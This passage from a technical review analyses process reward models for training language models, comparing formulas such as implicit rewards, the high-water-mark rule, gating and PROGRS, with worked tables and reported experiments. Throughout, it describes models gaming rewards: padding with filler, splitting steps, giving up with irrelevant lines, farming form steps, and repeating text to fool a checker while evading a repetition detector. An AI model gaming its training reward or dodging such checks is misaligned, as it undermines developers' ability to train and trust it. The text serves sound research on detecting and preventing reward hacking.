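The first formula uses the scorer as a baseline, as potential-based shaping with a zero final potential would. The second trains on the token rewards directly, and it did much better. The two formulas differ only by $v_{\mathrm{end}}$, which is the same for every token of an answer. Because a baseline that depends only on earlier text leaves the average update unchanged, the improvement must come from $v_{\mathrm{end}}$, a learned score for the whole answer. Cui and colleagues conclude that implicit scorers work better as rewards than as baselines. Their formulas suggest the narrower conclusion that, in this comparison, the improvement came from the term that the shaping theorem removes, which carries no information about individual steps.

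*MT-RewardTree* (2025), which applies the idea to machine translation, describes each implicit reward as the change in the expected outcome reward, which would make it a progress reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) disputes how reliable the intermediate values are. Training fits the log-ratio only for complete answers, but the method also applies it to unfinished text. Many ways of dividing a total among tokens fit the training data equally well, so the total can be correct even if the wrong tokens get the credit.

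### The high-water mark

Wang and colleagues reward a step only when it reaches a higher likelihood than every earlier step, a method first published as *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026). They prove that inserting steps that set no new high, as most filler does not, leaves the total reward unchanged. They don't divide the total by the number of steps, because inserting such steps would then lower the score.

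The stated reason for the record rule is that plain differences could reward a model for lowering the likelihood and then restoring it. But such a loop earns nothing in total if falls are penalized as much as rises are rewarded. The problem arises only when falls are not penalized, as with the bicycle. The record rule removes the penalty for falls, then prevents the loop by not rewarding the model twice for the same gain. Because mistakes are not penalized, the wrong pen solution keeps the 0.8 it earned for its first two steps.

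The total also depends on where the steps are cut. The method measures the likelihood only where steps end, so each new cut adds another chance to set a record. An extra cut can raise the reward but never lower it, as long as the added marker does not itself lower the likelihood. In the table, merging steps two to four halves the reward because the peak after the second step is no longer measured. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that longer answers have more chances to set a record, including through noise. If the likelihood is flat on average and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected maximum is about 0.21 above the average for 4 steps and 0.35 for 16.

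Wang and colleagues compared how well different totals tracked success on 84 solutions to GSM8K problems. The rank correlation was 0.573 for the summed likelihoods, 0.600 for their mean and 0.671 for the high-water mark. The difference between the last likelihood and the first reached 0.670, so the high-water rule added almost nothing. In training, they add up the gains, compare the total with those of the other answers in the group, and give every reasoning token the same advantage. This advantage has a weight of 0.01, against 1 for the outcome. A variant that assigned credit to individual steps scored 0.5 points lower on average, in single runs.

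Their ablations at 3 billion parameters test the reward without self-training on correct solutions. Adding it to the outcome reward raised average accuracy on four text benchmarks from 63.9% to 64.9%, but accuracy on four benchmarks with images fell from 54.2% to 53.0%.

The step counts come from two worked examples on MATH problems, one about sums of divisors and the other about the tangent of an angle in a triangle.

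| Problem and training reward | Steps | Tokens | Tokens per step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors, high-water mark | 20 | 941 | 47 | Right |
| Divisors, outcome only | 7 | 666 | 95 | Wrong |
| Triangle, high-water mark | 19 | 1,199 | 63 | Wrong |
| Triangle, outcome only | 5 | 1,060 | 212 | Right |

In both examples, the model trained with the high-water mark wrote roughly three to four times as many steps but at most 41% more tokens, so its steps were much shorter. A reward that favors splitting solutions into smaller steps would produce this pattern. The researchers describe the solution to the triangle problem as over-decomposed, and a slip in one of its many small calculations led to the wrong answer. They chose both examples by hand and report no average step count, so this is at most suggestive evidence of step splitting.

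## Combining step scores with a checked final answer

A success reward gives one score to every right answer and a lower score to every wrong one. Among answers with the same success reward, the step scores still determine which ones training makes more likely. The developer therefore has to choose how to combine the two rewards, as well as how to combine the step scores.

### Three ways to combine them

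Let $S$ be a solution's total step score under any aggregation rule, and let $C$ be 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest combination is a weighted sum, which Gao and colleagues used with $w=5$ and $\alpha=1$:

$$R=wC+\alpha S.$$

A gate counts the step scores only when the answer is right:

$$R=C\,(w+\alpha S).$$

Developers can also leave the rewards alone and change the advantage. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for GRPO, PROGRS, that does this:

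$$A=A_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\tilde S,\qquad \tilde S=\begin{cases}S & \text{if } C=1,\\ S-\mu & \text{if } C=0.\end{cases}$$

Here $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage computed from the success reward, and $\mu$ is the average step total of the wrong answers in the group. Wrong answers therefore get no bonus on average, while right answers keep their full step total. (Selective Advantage also makes step credit depend on the outcome, but one step at a time.)

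The table applies all three forms to the pen problem, with the mean as $S$ and every weight set to 1. For the adjusted advantage, the group has four right and four wrong answers, and only one answer changes. For right answers, the starting point is the corrected solution, whose merged line scores 0.90.

| Version | Wrong answer, weighted sum | Wrong answer, gate | Wrong answer, adjusted advantage | Right answer, all three forms |
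|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.775 | 0 | −1.000 | 1.900 |
| A. Append four filler steps | 0.863 | 0 | −0.934 | 1.925 |
| B. Split step 1 into three | 0.833 | 0 | −0.956 | 1.917 |
| C. Merge steps 2 to 4 | 0.825 | 0 | −0.963 | 1.925 |
| D. Write one irrelevant line | 0.900 | 0 | −0.906 | — |

Of the three forms, only the gate stops the manipulations from raising the reward for wrong answers. On right answers, padding, splitting and merging can raise the reward under all three forms, and which of them do depends on the rule used to compute $S$, as in the earlier comparison of the four rules. For example, with a gate and a plain sum, adding four lines of filler to the corrected solution would still raise its step part from 3.60 to 7.40.

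Giving up with an irrelevant line (D) replaces a possible right answer with a certain wrong one, so it raises the expected reward only on hard problems. With the weights in the table, an honest attempt earns 1.900 if it is right and 0.775 if it is wrong, while giving up always earns 0.900. Under the weighted sum, giving up is therefore better when the model solves the problem less than one time in nine. Raising $w$ to 5 lowers that threshold to about one time in 41. Under the gate, an honest attempt is better whenever the model has any chance of a right answer.

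*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted mix in practice, combining a format reward, an accuracy reward and a PRM reward in the ratio 1:4:3. Its step total is a weighted average of the step scores divided by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The divisor stops padding from raising the reward in the pen example, but it favors short answers. If a plain average replaces the weighted one, an irrelevant line in the required format has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on problems that the model solves less than about one time in five. The paper's stronger model did not give up in this way. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, while its average answer length fell from 11,815 tokens to 2,779.

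### Gates and the problem of total failure

Verma adopted a gate after the search agent described earlier learned to collect its bonuses on wrong answers. The new reward was

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{bonuses}-\text{penalties}),$$

where $F_1$ measures how far the agent's answer overlaps with the known one, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The factor in front of the bonuses is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

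The gate may have mattered less than that account suggests. In a later ablation without it, the agent did not collapse but did worse, and Verma concludes that gating improves the result rather than preventing collapse. The formula also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that fails after twenty redundant searches gets the same reward, 0, as one that fails after a single sensible search.

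A web agent completing a form has natural intermediate steps: open the page, fill in the fields, reach the review page, submit. Verma warns that if each step earns a reward independently, the agent keeps filling in fields and never submits the form. A hard gate on submission ends this farming, because the steps earn nothing unless the agent submits. But if every attempt fails, the gate sets every reward to 0, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Verma gives no figures for this failure either.

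The second problem grows as the success rate falls. If the agent succeeds on 1% of attempts and training samples eight at a time, 92% of groups contain no success, so a gated reward produces no update from them. The share is 66% at a 5% success rate, and 5% at a 31% success rate, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues' model reached on MATH. A gate therefore suits tasks that the model can already sometimes do. A weighted sum keeps some signal on other tasks, but what the model learns there depends on the PRM alone.

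Verma's remedy divides the rewards into three classes. Rewards and penalties for valid format, safe actions and loops apply to every attempt. Rewards for progress apply when a program confirms a change in the state of the page, such as a field now holding the correct value. Rewards for efficiency are given only after the agent has succeeded or made confirmed progress. A reward for a field's contents is hard to farm if it is given only once, because filling in the same field again changes nothing.

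A case in *Lean4AgenticRL* illustrates how much information a hard gate can discard. The researchers ran their 27-billion-parameter software agent on one difficult task at four points in training. The outcome reward was −1 at the start and after 40 and 80 updates, while the number of work stages that passed their check rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. After 120 updates, the agent solved the task with 5 of 5 stages passing. The researchers picked this task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often step rewards rise before the first success.

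The step reward can instead be the part that gives no training signal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find the mistakes in an agent's work. On a failed attempt, the step reward multiplies two scores, one for leaving correct steps alone and one for catching real mistakes. The product is 0 until the model catches at least one mistake, and if none of the model's analyses in a group catches one, that group gives no update. The paper therefore gives this reward a weight of 0.7 and adds a reward of 0.3 for correctly judging whether the whole attempt succeeded, which the model can learn earlier.

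### PROGRS: adjusting the advantage by the outcome

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues designed PROGRS to handle wrong answers that a PRM rates highly. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest value of an expression in four positive numbers. The model treated the numbers as equal and answered 3/4, although the right value is about 0.81. The reasoning read well, and its step total was 0.736. The wrong answers in its group averaged 0.643, and PROGRS subtracts that average, which leaves a bonus of 0.093.

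Suppose one answer in a group of four is right and $\lambda$ is 1. Each wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −0.58. Adding the full 0.736 gives +0.16, so training would make this wrong answer more likely. Adding 0.093 instead keeps the total negative, at −0.48.

The adjusted score turns out to be a weighted sum in disguise. For right and wrong answers alike, the definition is equivalent to

$$\tilde S=S+\mu C-\mu .$$

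The final $-\mu$ is the same for every answer in the group, so it acts much like a baseline. The remaining terms are the step total and an extra success reward of $\mu$. PROGRS therefore gives success more weight whenever the PRM overrates a group's wrong answers. In the paper's data, wrong answers had an average step total of 0.558, so the typical increase is about $0.56\lambda$.

The paper instead argues that subtracting $\mu$ leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, and it reports that the variance of the wrong answers' bonuses fell by about 76%. The argument would hold if training subtracted $\mu$ from every answer, but it subtracts $\mu$ only from wrong ones. This also pushes the model toward right answers, which is probably part of why the method works.

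The adjustment does not remove the incentive to inflate a wrong answer. If a group has $n$ wrong answers and the step total of one increases, its adjusted score rises by a fraction $1-1/n$ of that increase, because the increase also raises the average. In a group of eight wrong answers, the outcome advantage is zero, so the PRM's ranking alone determines the update, and an inflated answer retains seven eighths of its gain.

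PROGRS's own step total does not block the manipulations either. It divides a solution into blocks of three steps, lowers a block's average when its scores vary a lot, and then averages the blocks. Filler with steady scores avoids this reduction. The wrong pen solution scores 0.691 under this rule, and manipulations A to D raise its score to 0.782, 0.733, 0.696 and 0.900.

### The experiments with PROGRS

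Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH problems, with a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that here used only the success reward. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks and an average calculated from all six published benchmark results, including those on the small AMC and AIME sets.

| Training method | Answers per problem | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench | Average of six |
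|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 8 | 68.4 | 14.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| Success reward alone | 16 | 69.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1 | 23.6 | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS without the outcome adjustment | 8 | 67.8 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| PROGRS without the penalty for varying scores | 8 | 71.8 | 20.2 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

With the outcome adjustment, adding step scores raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 6.5 points over the success reward with the same number of answers. Without the adjustment, step scores slightly lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The gain is larger than most in this field, and each figure averages ten runs. The paper calls these "independent runs" but elsewhere refers to evaluation runs, so it is unclear whether the reported spread includes differences between training runs.

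The paper also compares PROGRS with four other ways of using the PRM, all with four answers per problem. Subtracting a single average from every answer, right or wrong, reached 63.8% on MATH-500, ten points below PROGRS. That method has no extra weight on success, so the gap is consistent with the extra weight producing much of PROGRS's gain. The paper doesn't include the direct test, a run with a plain weighted sum and a larger success reward. In its results, the single-average method scored higher than PROGRS on the 2024 AIME, 13.3% to 10.7%, and slightly higher on AMC23, although the paper claims that PROGRS scored highest on all six benchmarks in this comparison.

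The advantage mostly disappeared on a larger model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PROGRS with eight answers scored 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for the better of two runs trained on the success reward alone. But that run beat PROGRS on AMC23, 66.0% to 57.0%, and on both AIME sets. Averaged over all six benchmarks, PROGRS scored 42.1% and the success reward 42.6%.

### A collapse despite verified answers

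Cheng and colleagues compute separate advantages for the step reward and the final-answer reward, then add them. Their best model came from a mixed setting in which a tenth of the problems had known answers. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B in this setting with the step rewards doubled, and that run collapsed.

Until update 360, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, and training carried on normally. At update 361, the checker first marked long, highly repetitive answers correct. Accuracy and rewards dropped sharply at update 365.

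The checker reads only the final answer, so it accepts a solution that states the right answer and then repeats itself up to the length limit. This is the most extreme form of manipulation A. The researchers tried giving these solutions a success reward of 0 instead of 1, but this didn't help much because the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition measure could not detect.

This run differs from the 2024 collapse under summed scores because the minimum-form rule gives almost no reward for added filler. But neither reward discouraged the repetition. With the tiny baseline described earlier, step scores already gave most answers without a bad step a positive advantage. Doubling the step rewards doubled that advantage, which probably made the collapse more likely. The paper describes no such collapse in the ordinary mixed run on the same model, but it doesn't compare the two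 runs update by update.

### How gaming shows in training logs

Developers can watch for these habits during training, but each of the usual measures has blind spots.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | A and B raise it; C and D lower it | Filler that replaces real steps one for one, or merging and padding that cancel out |
| Answer length in tokens | A raises it; D lowers it | B and C, which barely change the amount of text |
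| Share of answers cut off at the length limit | A, once it is extreme | Moderate padding, and B, C and D |
| Repetition score | A with copied lines | A with varied wording, and B, C and D |
| Reward rising while held-out accuracy falls | Any manipulation that costs right answers, above all D | A, B and C on answers that stay right |

The repetition score that Cheng and colleagues used compares the text from each starting point with the text from every other starting point and measures how long the two stay identical. They count an answer as highly repetitive if it scores above 0.2. Their model could repeat itself without a high score by using near-synonyms, which break the match.

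They also logged these figures separately for right and wrong answers. This was essential because wrong answers had long been repetitive without doing harm, and an overall average would have mixed them with the few repetitive right answers that came just before the collapse.

Answer length is easy to misread. Li and colleagues found that answers grew steadily longer in training whether they used the minimum, mean or maximum step score. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so under that rule the step scores cannot have caused the growth by rewarding extra steps. The accuracy reward is a more likely cause. The number of tokens per step is more informative, because it falls when the model splits steps but need not fall when the model adds useful reasoning.

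When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues removed their outcome adjustment, answers got longer on four of the six benchmarks, by about 10% on the 2025 AIME, and slightly shorter on the other two. They interpret the longer answers as reasoning that earns higher PRM scores without being more correct. The token counts are consistent with mild padding, but the paper doesn't report step counts, so we can't tell whether the model split its steps.

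Comparing the reward with held-out accuracy is the most direct check, but it needs a large enough test. Verma calculates that when accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points on a test of 36 questions and about 4 on a test of 500. The 6.9-point fall in the search agent's accuracy would be within the smaller test's margin of error. Verma therefore recommends logging every answer in full, along with each component of its reward, so that developers can see which component is rising and recount steps or repetitions later.

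The check can also come too late to catch a collapse. In Verma's runs, the training curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 updates, while the run with doubled step rewards collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 updates, so a developer who tested only the saved copies could have found a working model at update 350 and a collapsed one at update 400.
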